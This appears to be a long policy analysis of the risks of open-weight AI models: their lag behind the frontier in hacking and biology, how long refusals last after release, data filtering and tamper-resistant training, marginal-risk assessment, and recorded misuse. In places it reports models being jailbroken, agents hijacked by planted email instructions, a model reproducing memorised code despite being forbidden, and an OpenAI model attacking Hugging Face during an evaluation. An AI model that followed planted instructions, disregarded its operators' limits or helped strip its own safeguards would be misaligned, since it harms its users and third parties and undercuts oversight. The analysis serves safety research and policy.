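Another problem with tests that use public software is that models may remember the original code. To test GLM-5.3, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code, which can reveal what has changed. It repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when explicitly forbidden to. Irregular has seen closed models use memorised code too, so this doesn't necessarily distort estimates of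 how far open models lag. But a high score on familiar code may exaggerate how well any model would find flaws in a company's private software.

Nobody outside Moonshot appears to have published a hacking score for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and results from Moonshot's internal test cannot be compared with those from ExploitBench or AISI's tasks. The Indian Express reports that K3.1 Pro beat its predecessor, Kimi K3, on the internal test, so it is probably at least as capable at hacking. It is not known whether K3.1 Pro is better at hacking than GLM-5.3.

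### Biology

There is much less evidence on biology than on hacking. Hacking is fairly easy to test because a computer can check whether an exploit works, and a tester can repeat the exercise hundreds of times. An expert has to grade answers about pathogens, and even a correct answer may not help someone who cannot do the laboratory work. Testers also have good reason to keep the questions and answers private.

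CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 tests models on sensitive biological questions, but it measures their willingness to answer rather than their biological capability. CAISI recorded how often each model complied and how much relevant detail it gave. GLM-5.2 complied less often than the other Chinese models tested, but it complied much more often than the American models and gave more detailed answers than they did. Public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

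CAISI did not check whether any of the answers were correct. A model could comply with every request and still give useless advice, so these results cannot measure a lag in biological capability. CAISI also tested the American models with the filters ordinary customers face, and GLM-5.2 without added filters, as a person running a private copy would use it. This is a fair comparison of what people can get from each model, but it does not show how much of the difference comes from the models' own training rather than from filters.

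General science tests give some indirect evidence about capability. GLM-5.2 matched Mythos Preview on GPQA Diamond and trailed it on FrontierScience, two tests that mix biology with physics and chemistry. The results suggest that open models know nearly as much ordinary science as closed ones, but the tests do not measure whether a model can plan or troubleshoot dangerous work.

The British government has published stronger claims about frontier systems in general. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published by the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology in December 2025, summarised two years of the institute's testing. It reported that AI systems were outperforming PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they could not previously have done. If open models follow the frontier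 in biology as quickly as they do in general capability, the best ones reached that level during 2026.

That guess is plausible for knowledge but less secure for practical help, which researchers can measure properly only by putting novices in a laboratory. AISI says its hacking results support no inferences about other capabilities. GLM-5.3 illustrates why, since Z.ai greatly improved one skill through post-training in about two months. A developer could do the same for biology, or leave the relevant material out of the training data and fall much further behind the frontier in biology than in general capability.

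Even if open-weight models trail the frontier by as much in biology as in hacking, the lag would probably help defenders less, because vaccines take much longer to develop than software fixes.

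## Whether safety training survives an open release

AISI counts defenders' preparation time up to the day an equally capable open-weight model is released. If that model kept refusing harmful requests after its release, defenders would have more time. The extra time depends on how much safety training the developer gave the model and how long that training lasts once others have the weights.

### What the models refuse on arrival

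In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated R1 called R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4). R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

CAISI announced the results alongside a statement from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The announcement plainly had a political purpose, but that could hardly explain so large a difference. Open weights don't fully explain it either, since gpt-oss has them too. Developers can train a model to refuse before they publish its weights, and DeepSeek seems to have done less of this than its American competitors.

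GLM-5.2 did better in some ways when CAISI tested it, without added filters, for its July 2026 report.

| Test | What CAISI tried | What GLM-5.2 did |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious hacking requests | 30 single requests, alone and with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks | Refused most of them, with or without a jailbreak |
| Building exploits | 10 tasks from ExploitBench, up to 300 messages each | Never refused |
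| Sensitive biology | A private set of questions | Answered more often than the American models, less often than other Chinese ones |
| Agent hijacking | The most effective of 31 public attacks | Never fell for one |

The two hacking results are compatible because the tasks were worded differently. CAISI stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose in each of its 30 requests, because so much hacking work also has legitimate uses. The exploit tasks stated no such purpose. GLM-5.2 apparently responds much more to stated intent than to the work itself, and few criminals would need to state their intent.

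Thirty requests and ten tasks are small samples. A model that refused a quarter of all exploit tasks would still refuse none of ten about one time in 18. But SaferAI also saw no refusals from GLM-5.2 in its hacking tests. It saw none in biology either, which is harder to reconcile with CAISI's finding that the model refused some sensitive questions. SaferAI used dual-use tasks, so the explanation may again be that the model refuses only what looks openly dangerous. Z.ai has not said what it intended. It published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web.

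GLM-5.3, the successor Z.ai published in August 2026, behaves in much the same way. Irregular ran the official release through its 13 attack scenarios and it refused none, Help Net Security reports. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic say that Z.ai released the model "without meaningful safeguards". That is slightly too strong, because the model refused a direct malicious request in their own tests, as Kumari notes. But simple techniques got past its refusals more than half the time, and the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so Irregular's result is useful support for the Anthropic researchers' findings.

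### A kind of safety that people keep

Agent hijacking is a different problem from misuse. An AI agent reading someone's email may follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a message. CAISI tests for this by hiding attacks in the emails, calendar events and documents of a simulated office. In 2025, agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow the planted instructions than agents built on the American frontier models. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details within the simulation.

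GLM-5.2 resisted every public attack in CAISI's test. CAISI then used an automated system that rewrites its attack until it works. Breaking GLM-5.2's safeguards this way appeared to take more attempts than it did for the other open-weight models tested, but fewer than for the closed American models.

This protection is much more likely than refusal to last after release, because it serves the person running the model. A company that puts GLM-5.2 in charge of its inbox has no reason to remove the protection. Refusals protect third parties from the user, so the users they are meant to stop are the most likely to want them removed.

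AISI and CAISI (2026) both point out that anyone with a model's weights can remove its refusals. CAISI left every model's built-in refusals in place during its tests, so it presents its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the models.

### How much time refusals add

Suppose a closed model reaches some dangerous level of skill. An open-weight developer publishes an equally skilled model after a lag L. After a further time *a*, someone shares a copy without working safeguards. The skill is then available without safeguards after

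delay = L + *a*

The second term has been very small for recent models. It also depends on what the user asks for, because no one has to alter a model that doesn't refuse the request.

| Open-weight model | L, for hacking skill | *a* |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months on AISI's short tasks | None: testers got past its occasional refusals by asking again |
| GLM-5.2 | 4 months on AISI's short tasks | None for building exploits |
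| GLM-5.3 | 4 months, or 6–7 on Epoch AI's index | None for Irregular's attack scenarios; days for requests it refuses |

Kumari reports that several developers released modified versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its launch. Adding a week to a four-month lag lengthens it by about 6%. The lag would have doubled only if nobody who downloaded GLM-5.3 had managed to remove its refusals for four months.

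Numbers work against the developer here. If 200 capable people try to remove a safeguard, and each has only a 2% chance of success, the probability that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

That person can then share the result with everyone else. Cutting each person's chance of success to 0.1% lowers the figure to 18%, so a safeguard that is much harder to break would make a real difference. The calculation assumes the attempts are independent, but they aren't, because a safeguard with a hidden weakness may fail for everyone at once. Still, it shows why a defence that stops nearly every attacker may fail soon after release.

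It is harder to say how widely altered copies spread. The Hugging Face page for the weights, *GLM-5.3*, shows about 410,000 downloads in a month and links to three fine-tuned versions and 37 compressed ones. These links don't show which versions still refuse harmful requests, and they don't include copies shared elsewhere. People who download a copy also can't necessarily run it. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, and even the compressed versions need substantial hardware, according to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI*. A criminal without that hardware would have to rent it or find a host that doesn't vet its users. This probably deters casual users more than organised groups.

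With several open-weight developers, the delay depends on whichever of them gets there first:

delay = the smallest value of Lᵢ + *a*ᵢ across all developers *i*

Suppose one developer matches the frontier after four months and builds refusals that last a year. If another follows three months later with no safety training, the skill becomes available without safeguards after seven months rather than 16. The first developer's refusals still give defenders three useful months, but they stop making a difference once the second model comes out.

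Kumari points out that only vetted users could get some of the American models that CAISI compared with GLM-5.3, so L may have given some defenders no head start.

### Leaving the dangerous material out

A developer could try to keep a model from learning dangerous material at all, rather than relying on refusals. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a collaboration that included AISI researchers. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch and, for some of them, removed biological material that might help with weapons from the training text.

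To limit computation, the filter screened a very large body of text in stages. A list of technical terms flagged documents that might be a problem, and a classifier then checked those. Most documents never reached the classifier, and the whole process added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

The filtered models knew much less about the hazardous topics, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on biological-threat text. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. Safeguards added after the main training had usually lasted no more than a few dozen steps, so this was a more than tenfold improvement.

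The defence failed when a filtered model could get the information from outside, either from text in the prompt or through a search tool. This is a bigger weakness for current models than for the small ones in the experiment. GLM-5.3, for example, can take in up to a million tokens at once and call external tools, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Filtering would still keep a novice from learning the subject from the model alone, but it would do less against someone who has the right papers and wants help understanding them.

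Filtering may also work less well on larger models, and GLM-5.3 has about 109 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Larger models learn more from rare mentions, so the few documents that a filter misses might teach them more. They may also be able to infer some of the missing material from ordinary biology, which no developer would want to remove. *Deep Ignorance* measured knowledge with test questions, and low scores are only indirect evidence of what a person could do in a laboratory with a model's help.

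Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. Pathogen work depends on specific facts that appear in a fairly small number of documents and that most users don't need. Hacking, however, relies on the same knowledge that makes a model good at writing and repairing programs. Moonshot's filtering of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the main attempt on a frontier-sized model in 2026, fits this pattern. It lowered the model's score on the company's own hacking test by less than ten percentage points, a much smaller effect than *Deep Ignorance* reported. That result also doesn't show how quickly someone else could train the skill back in.

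Z.ai's experience suggests that a developer who wanted to limit a model's hacking skill would need to monitor its training tasks as well as filter its training text. GLM-5.3 gained this skill in post-training, where it was trained on tasks in simulated working environments. Z.ai writes in *GLM-5.3* that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up this training. The company had deliberately included tasks that rewarded the model for finding software flaws, but according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it hadn't intended the model's score at exploiting flaws to more than double.

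A developer that filters its training data also loses the ability to offer the missing skill to vetted defenders, unless it trains another model. Research by Anthropic and AE Studio on separable modules may eventually help with this. If a dangerous skill sat in one part of the network, a developer could keep the full model for its own service and publish the weights without that part. But it would be hard to show that no useful trace of the skill remained in the published weights.

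### Training a model to resist alteration

Other researchers accept that the model will contain dangerous knowledge and try to make its safeguards hard to train away. The developer repeatedly simulates an attacker who alters the model, measures how harmful the altered version is, and adjusts the original weights so that the alteration achieves less. In simplified form, with θ for the weights and T(θ) for the weights after the simulated attack, training minimises

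error on ordinary tasks(θ) + λ × harmful ability(T(θ))

The number λ sets how much ordinary performance the developer will sacrifice for protection. Raising λ strengthens the safeguard, but setting it too high makes the model worse at everything.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) applied a method of this kind to a model with 8 billion parameters. In its tests, the protection lasted much longer than earlier methods had. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) re-examined this method and another defence. It found that small changes to the test conditions could make the safeguards fail, and that researchers could very easily convince themselves and their readers that a safeguard was more durable than it was.

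A developer can simulate only the attacks it has thought of, while an attacker can study the finished weights for as long as he likes and try something else. Cryptographers deal with a similar imbalance by publishing their designs and giving others years to try to break them. An AI developer that publishes its weights gets the same scrutiny, but if the safeguard breaks, it can't replace the copies people have already downloaded.

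The value of such training is probably that it makes removal harder. If restoring a dangerous capability took a skilled team and a large computing budget, a lone amateur would have to wait for someone else to do it and share the result. That could matter in biology, where presumably few people have both the skill and the intent to do harm. It would matter less in hacking, where capable people routinely share tools, often for good reasons.

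### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI assumed that someone would defeat the model's safeguards, and it studied how dangerous the model could then become. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

The team worked with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, with about 117 billion parameters. They acted as a well-equipped adversary and trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They then ran the resulting versions through OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities and compared them with closed models and other open-weight models.

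The altered versions of gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model OpenAI had released that April. OpenAI had already placed o3 below the level it calls "High" in both fields, so OpenAI concluded that even a hostile expert could not bring gpt-oss up to that level. Gpt-oss might have slightly increased the biology capabilities available from open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

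The biggest problem with refusal tests is that they describe the model only as it is on the day of release. OpenAI's test avoids this because it is meant to show what the model will be like after outsiders have modified it, which matters much more for an open-weight model. The result is more reassuring because OpenAI had advantages that most attackers lack, including its own training methods and people who knew the model well.

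The test result is still an estimate, though, and could prove too low. Someone with gpt-oss in 2027 will be able to use training techniques that nobody had in 2025, and could also connect the model to better tools. To allow for this, a developer has to leave a margin between its test result and the danger level, but no one knows how wide that margin should be.

OpenAI could argue that its release added little because other open-weight models were nearly as good. If every developer reasons this way, each can publish a model slightly more capable than the last, and the total increase may be large even though each step is small. The comparison with o3 avoids this problem because it uses a fixed level of danger.

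A similar test on GLM-5.3 could easily have come out differently. By Z.ai's own figures, the model was well ahead of every other open-weight model at building exploits, scoring 54.4% on ExploitBench compared with 32.2% for Kimi K3. Z.ai could not have argued, as OpenAI did, that open models with comparable ability already existed.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights. According to Axios, the company said it needed about two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In the meantime, selected security partners would use the model in controlled environments. Paying customers could already use it through Z.ai's service.

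Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that works on AI safety, told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights. He took this case as a sign that Chinese developers are getting better at managing the risks of open weights.

Z.ai told Reuters that it had added several layers of protection, including a system to screen risky requests, another to monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. The company also planned to limit the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users. All of these measures except the training depend on Z.ai running the model. Once the weights were public, people running their own copies would have only that training, and they could remove it.

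The weights came out about two weeks later, as promised. IlSoftware.it reports that the licence requires some companies that sell access to the model to undergo a security review by Z.ai if their revenue is above a threshold. This gives Z.ai some influence over the large hosts, where many ordinary customers will use GLM-5.3. The requirement doesn't affect people who run the model privately.

The effect of the two weeks of testing is unclear. The model card released with the weights, *GLM-5.3*, lists results on 16 benchmarks, of which three measure hacking skill and none measures refusal. The card omits what the security partners found and whether Z.ai altered the model in response. If the delay was meant to make the model decline to attack networks, it failed, given Irregular's experience with the released version.

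The delay did more for defenders, at least in principle. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, including some in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software. It also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. If maintainers fix a flaw before the weights come out, attackers with GLM-5.3 can't use it on up-to-date systems. But two weeks leaves little time for this, whereas Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview gave its chosen partners several months.

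Z.ai weakened the delay by releasing a smaller model's weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that this model, the 320-billion-parameter GLM-5.3 Flash, came out under an MIT licence while the main model's weights were apparently still to come. In Anthropic's tests, according to Kumari, Flash combined two publicly known flaws, one of them in Chrome, into a working exploit. This took eight hours of the model's time and 20 minutes of a researcher's, and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. The result suggests that a delay should cover every model that shares the dangerous skill, though it doesn't show that Flash equals the larger model, because known flaws are easier to exploit than new ones.

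A more serious limitation is that Z.ai announced the length of the delay at the start. It may have been ready to postpone further if its partners had found something alarming, but it never said what result would have led it to do so. A longer delay would also have been awkward, given the public promise and the waiting customers.

On 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to the GLM-5.3 launch. Z.ai answered that small security teams and open-source maintainers also need these tools, and that a few closed companies should not decide who gets them. The two weeks did little to settle this disagreement. By the earlier calculation, they lengthened a delay of four months or more by about a tenth.

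### What no current method achieves

AISI says that "no current approach guarantees safety", although several could meaningfully reduce the risk, especially together. Casper and colleagues, some of whom work at AISI, set out 16 open technical problems in training data, training methods, testing, deployment and the tracking of models after release. Several correspond to failures in the work described above. No one has shown that a frontier-sized model's refusals can withstand a determined person who has the weights. Filtering training data has not stopped a model from using dangerous information that the user supplies. Nobody can test how capable a model will become with methods that don't exist yet, or keep track of all its copies.

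Better tools exist for people who want to use open-weight models responsibly. The French developer Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that checks text and images against rules written in plain language, The Next Web reports. Mistral says the classifier performs as well as models seven times its size. A school or a bank can put such a filter in front of any open-weight model to guard against careless or dishonest users of its own service, but attackers who run their own copy of the model will leave the filter out.

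The advice to combine defences also applies less well to open models. On a closed service, a user who defeats one defence still faces the others, but on a private copy the defences that remain are all in one file that the attacker controls. For example, filtering removes dangerous knowledge from the weights, and refusal training could stop a model from working with dangerous text in the prompt, but an attacker who removes the refusals can then supply that text. The combination still makes an attack more laborious, because he has to remove the refusals and find the text himself. Finding the text may be the hardest step for a person with little training in biology.

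## Whether open weights add to the harm already possible

An attacker gains little by downloading an open model if a search engine or a jailbroken closed model would give the same help. Supporters of open release therefore want regulators to judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a procedure for assessing this. Some of the paper's 25 authors worked for companies with a stake in open release, including Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face, but most came from universities and non-profits.

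### The test, step by step

The procedure takes one kind of misuse at a time:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the existing risk, meaning the harm that is possible without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters, laws and security teams.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. An open model may repeat what Wikipedia already offers, or it may let attackers do something new or overwhelm a defence.
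5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk, including with open models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. They concluded that none of the six had shown an added risk, not that the studies were wrong.

When the authors applied the test to sexual images made without the subject's consent, they found that open models added considerable risk. People had fine-tuned open image models to depict specific individuals, and many of these models could run on a phone, where no host could control their use. The authors judged the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws. As of early 2024, they knew of no evidence that criminals had used open models to find such flaws, and they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools.

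### A cyber case: from security fix to exploit

A criminal group might wait for software makers to publish security fixes, work out from each fix what was wrong with the old version, and then attack organisations that haven't installed the fix.

The existing risk is high. Hackers were working out exploits from software fixes by hand long before language models, and some have now automated the whole process. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in November, describes one such system, exploit_agent. According to NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*, it compares popular web software before and after each fix, writes an exploit and launches it without human help. Google's analysts found it on an exposed server, alongside data stolen from victims. It used both closed frontier models and models running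 locally, so it is hard to say how much less its operator could have done without open weights.

Criminals can also buy stolen access to closed models. IT-Administrator's *Google warnt* reports prices of $0.10 to $25 per million tokens on Russian- and Chinese-language markets, where sellers spread customers' requests across a pool of hijacked accounts. Some sellers offer models with the safeguards already disabled.

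The existing defences are quick patching, network monitoring, and AI providers' ability to refuse requests and close accounts. Monitoring still works fairly well because automated attack systems produce easily noticed traffic and leave recognisable traces.

Open weights remove the providers' part of this defence. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), Roye Bass of the security company Halcyon says that criminals who used to buy malicious chatbots, jailbreak prompts and stolen keys can now download GLM-5.2 and build their own. They may not need a closed model for the hardest step, since GLM-5.3 has turned fixes for Firefox into working exploits.

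The best defence is to install fixes sooner, which organisations need to do anyway because closed models create the same threat. The 2024 assumption about access now holds only in part. Defenders who can use the best closed models still have better tools than attackers who rely on open ones, but other defenders may have no advantage. The added risk is probably moderate, and higher than in 2024. It is highest from attackers who have their own hardware and value secrecy, and lower from those who are content to use stolen accounts.

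### A biological case: novices in a laboratory

The threat here is a person with little laboratory experience who tries to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Much of the relevant information is already online. Kapoor and colleagues cited two 2024 studies in which language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet. Existing defences include the difficulty of the work, the need to obtain materials, and filters on closed models.

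To estimate the added risk, researchers need to know how much any model helps a novice and how much of that help a closed service would have refused. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied the first of these in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave about half of them AI models as well as the internet. The others had only the internet. Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025, without instructions for the tasks.

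The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that researchers use to carry genes. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each came from.

| | AI models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
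| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference in the main outcome could easily have arisen by chance (P = 0.759), and the difference in cell culture narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (P = 0.059). The group with AI also got further through the procedures, with more people reaching 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

Because so few people finished, the researchers later pooled the results from all the tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the results are also compatible with AI making success about a quarter less likely. The estimated probability that AI helps at all is about 86%.

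The participants' experiences may explain why the effect was small. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and novices may not have known enough to spot the mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show what healthy cells look like more clearly than text does. People who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells.

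### What the trial cannot show about 2026 models

The trial used closed models with their safety classifiers switched off, so it gives some idea of what a novice could get from an open-weight model of similar ability. The strongest model was probably GPT-5, which participants had only for the last two weeks. In April 2026, CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about level with GPT-5 in general ability. The trial is therefore a rough guide to the open models of that spring, if their knowledge of biology matched their general ability. It is a poor guide to Kimi K3.1 Pro. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with models from 2026.

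Even for 2025 models, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access to AI never uploaded a photograph to a model. A determined person with months to practise might get much more help. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

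In other ways the trial was easier than a real attempt. The laboratory was already equipped, the participants didn't have to obtain materials, and they did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. The trial also can't show how much AI would help a trained biologist, who could recognise bad answers and ask better questions.

AI helped much more with planning than with the laboratory work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a study in which non-experts wrote plans for recovering a virus. Those using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds (interval 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible plan compared with those using only the internet. Both results can be right, because a novice may have a sound plan and still be unable to carry it out.

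Closed services would refuse some of this help, but the institute has found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it has tested. It also found that, for some kinds of request, breaking the safeguards of one model took experts 40 times as much effort as breaking those of a model released six months earlier. As closed services become harder to misuse, open-weight models become more useful to attackers by comparison, even if the open models don't change.

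The evidence doesn't show that open weights have made a biological attack by a novice much more likely so far. A pandemic could do so much damage that even a 1.4-fold increase in a novice's chance of success would matter if that chance were already realistic, but it would change very little if the chance were almost zero. The trial can't show which is true, because nobody in it attempted the whole project.

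### Documented misuse

Security companies have linked several recent attacks to open-weight models. TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, has obtained scripts and logs from hackers affiliated with the Chinese government, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. One group used DeepSeek to write exploits, and another used it to map a company's web domains. A third attacked a Taiwanese company's email system with a Chinese model that was probably DeepSeek. TeamT5 says state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI, although other changes could have contributed. The firm had recorded no attack with Kimi K3 and thinks the model costs too much for hackers to run.

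In July 2026 Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, described a hacker who used DeepSeek to run an automated cyberattack campaign. He sent one instruction over Telegram and left the agent to choose its own targets, according to UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the agent tried and failed to exploit a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications.

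Closed models have a longer record of documented misuse:

- In June 2025 OpenAI banned accounts that Russian-speaking hackers had used to improve malicious software for Windows. They opened a new account for each conversation, made one small improvement and moved on, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Bans ChatGPT Accounts Used by Russian, Iranian, and Chinese Hacker Groups* (2025).
- Anthropic said that Chinese state-backed hackers used its programming tool, Claude Code, to attack 30 organisations in September 2025, with little human involvement. Another group got past Claude's safeguards by posing as an engineer running security tests, TeamT5 found.
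- Boko Haram militants in Nigeria have used mostly closed AI to plan attacks, according to a New York Times report cited in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

In October 2025 OpenAI said it had no evidence that its models had given attackers new offensive capabilities, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI releases disruption report for malicious uses of AI* (2025). The DeepSeek cases also mostly involve familiar kinds of attack. But AI could still increase the harm without new techniques if it lets the same few people attack twice as many companies.

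These cases also don't always show what the release of weights added. DeepSeek sells access to its models as well as publishing their weights, and the hackers may have used its service for some of the attacks. In those attacks, the help would have come from DeepSeek's weak safeguards rather than the published weights. TeamT5's chief analyst, Charles Li, says hackers choose DeepSeek because it is relatively powerful and its limits on hacking are very weak. He says they also want Western models but find those models' safeguards much harder to bypass. That suggests the safeguards on closed models deter some attackers, and that hackers benefit from having an alternative.

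### Why misuse on private machines is hard to count

No provider keeps records of what people do with a model on a private machine, so outsiders usually learn of such misuse only if the attacker makes a mistake or investigators recover files. Unit 42 discovered the DeepSeek campaign because the hacker's agent accidentally made its own home directory public.

The traces left on a victim's systems may not identify the model either. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face described the attack on its systems in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Its engineers had more than 17,000 recorded events but could not tell whether the attacker had used a jailbroken closed model or an unrestricted open one. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the attack had come from its models during an evaluation.

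The number of known cases is therefore weak evidence of which kind of model criminals use more. For illustration, if investigators learned of one in five cases on closed services and one in fifty on private machines, ten known cases of each would mean 50 actual cases on closed services and 500 on private machines. Nobody knows the real rates. In addition, most case reports come from companies that sell AI or security services, which may have commercial reasons to publicise some cases and keep others private.

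Policymakers should treat a lack of known cases as weak evidence of safety. It would be stronger evidence if the harm were one that people would notice whatever model caused it, such as an outbreak of an engineered disease.

### Hugging Face's defence

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the July attack with closed frontier models. Its engineers had to submit real attack commands and malicious code, which the providers' safeguards blocked because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The model helped it reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days, and that using its own machines also kept the attacker's data and the credentials in house.

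*What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) describes how an American model attacked Hugging Face, an American company, which turned to a Chinese open model to defend itself. In *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that attackers ignore safeguards, so defenders need the same capabilities, and that open release is the fastest way to provide them. David Sacks concluded that American companies should stop limiting their models on tasks that Chinese models will do. Hugging Face's own disclosure is more cautious. It advises defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own machines before an attack, but says the incident is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

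The incident is good evidence that an open-weight model can help in an emergency. It is weaker evidence for publishing the most capable models, because GLM-5.2 was behind the frontier and still good enough to analyse the logs. A quick way to verify security teams might also have prevented the refusals, but it would not have kept the data in house. Many organisations also lack the staff and computing power that Hugging Face had to set up a large model during an attack.

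### Who gains more

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI replied to Delangue that attackers adapt faster than hospitals can, and Google's figures give his claim some support. The number of published software flaws and the number of exploits both nearly doubled between January and August 2026. Exploits for flaws that had no fix yet rose more slowly, from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 in 2026, before jumping to 22 in August.

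Google's analysts say that language models are especially effective at exploiting flaws that developers have already fixed, because attackers can study the fix to find the flaw. In one case, attackers who were probably using AI were attacking hundreds of organisations four days after two flaws in PaperCut, a print-management program, became public. "For the most part, attackers aren't using new groundbreaking methods", Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, says in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*. He thinks defenders will need their own AI agents to keep up.

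Delangue and Papadatos may both be right, but about different defenders. A software company can use an open model to find flaws in its own code before release, and The Next Web reports that the technology company Cisco has published open-weight models for this purpose. A cloud provider can install a fix within hours. A hospital often has to wait for a supplier and then find a safe time to interrupt its systems, and a better model does little to shorten either delay. Wide access to hacking skill is therefore likely to help well-staffed defenders and hurt slow ones, at least until suppliers can deliver and install fixes automatically.

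### Small steps to a large risk

The strongest objection to the marginal-risk test is that each new release becomes part of the existing risk against which assessors judge the next one. If every release raised the chance of a serious attack by 5%, each assessment could correctly report a small increase, yet 15 releases would more than double the risk (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08).

Kapoor and colleagues allow for other baselines, including hypothetical ones. An assessor could compare every new model with the situation on a fixed date, or with a world in which no open-weight model has the skill being assessed. Small increases in harm would then add up instead of becoming part of the next model's baseline. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3 in this way.

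However, using a fixed baseline can mean blocking a model when an equally dangerous one is already available, which might prevent very little harm while denying people the model's benefits. A developer deciding whether to publish can reasonably ask what its own release would change. But a fixed baseline is better suited to a government setting rules for all developers, because it has to consider the combined effect of the whole series of releases.

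Even then, the test doesn't determine how much added risk is too much. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't a complete method for deciding whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh risks against benefits or cover dangers nobody has foreseen. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness based on rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. Tiers could stop the gradual drift if regulators set the limits in advance and kept them in place when a rival published first.

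## What the United States has done, and what a ban would require

In early December 2026, the United States had no federal rule that stopped a developer from publishing a model's weights or an ordinary company from downloading them, whatever the model could do. Congress's restrictions on Chinese models cover only what the government itself buys and uses, and the Commerce Department's newest rule limits the computing power that Chinese developers can rent abroad. The department has ordered a company to cut off access to particular AI models only once, in June 2026, and neither of the two models was open-weight.

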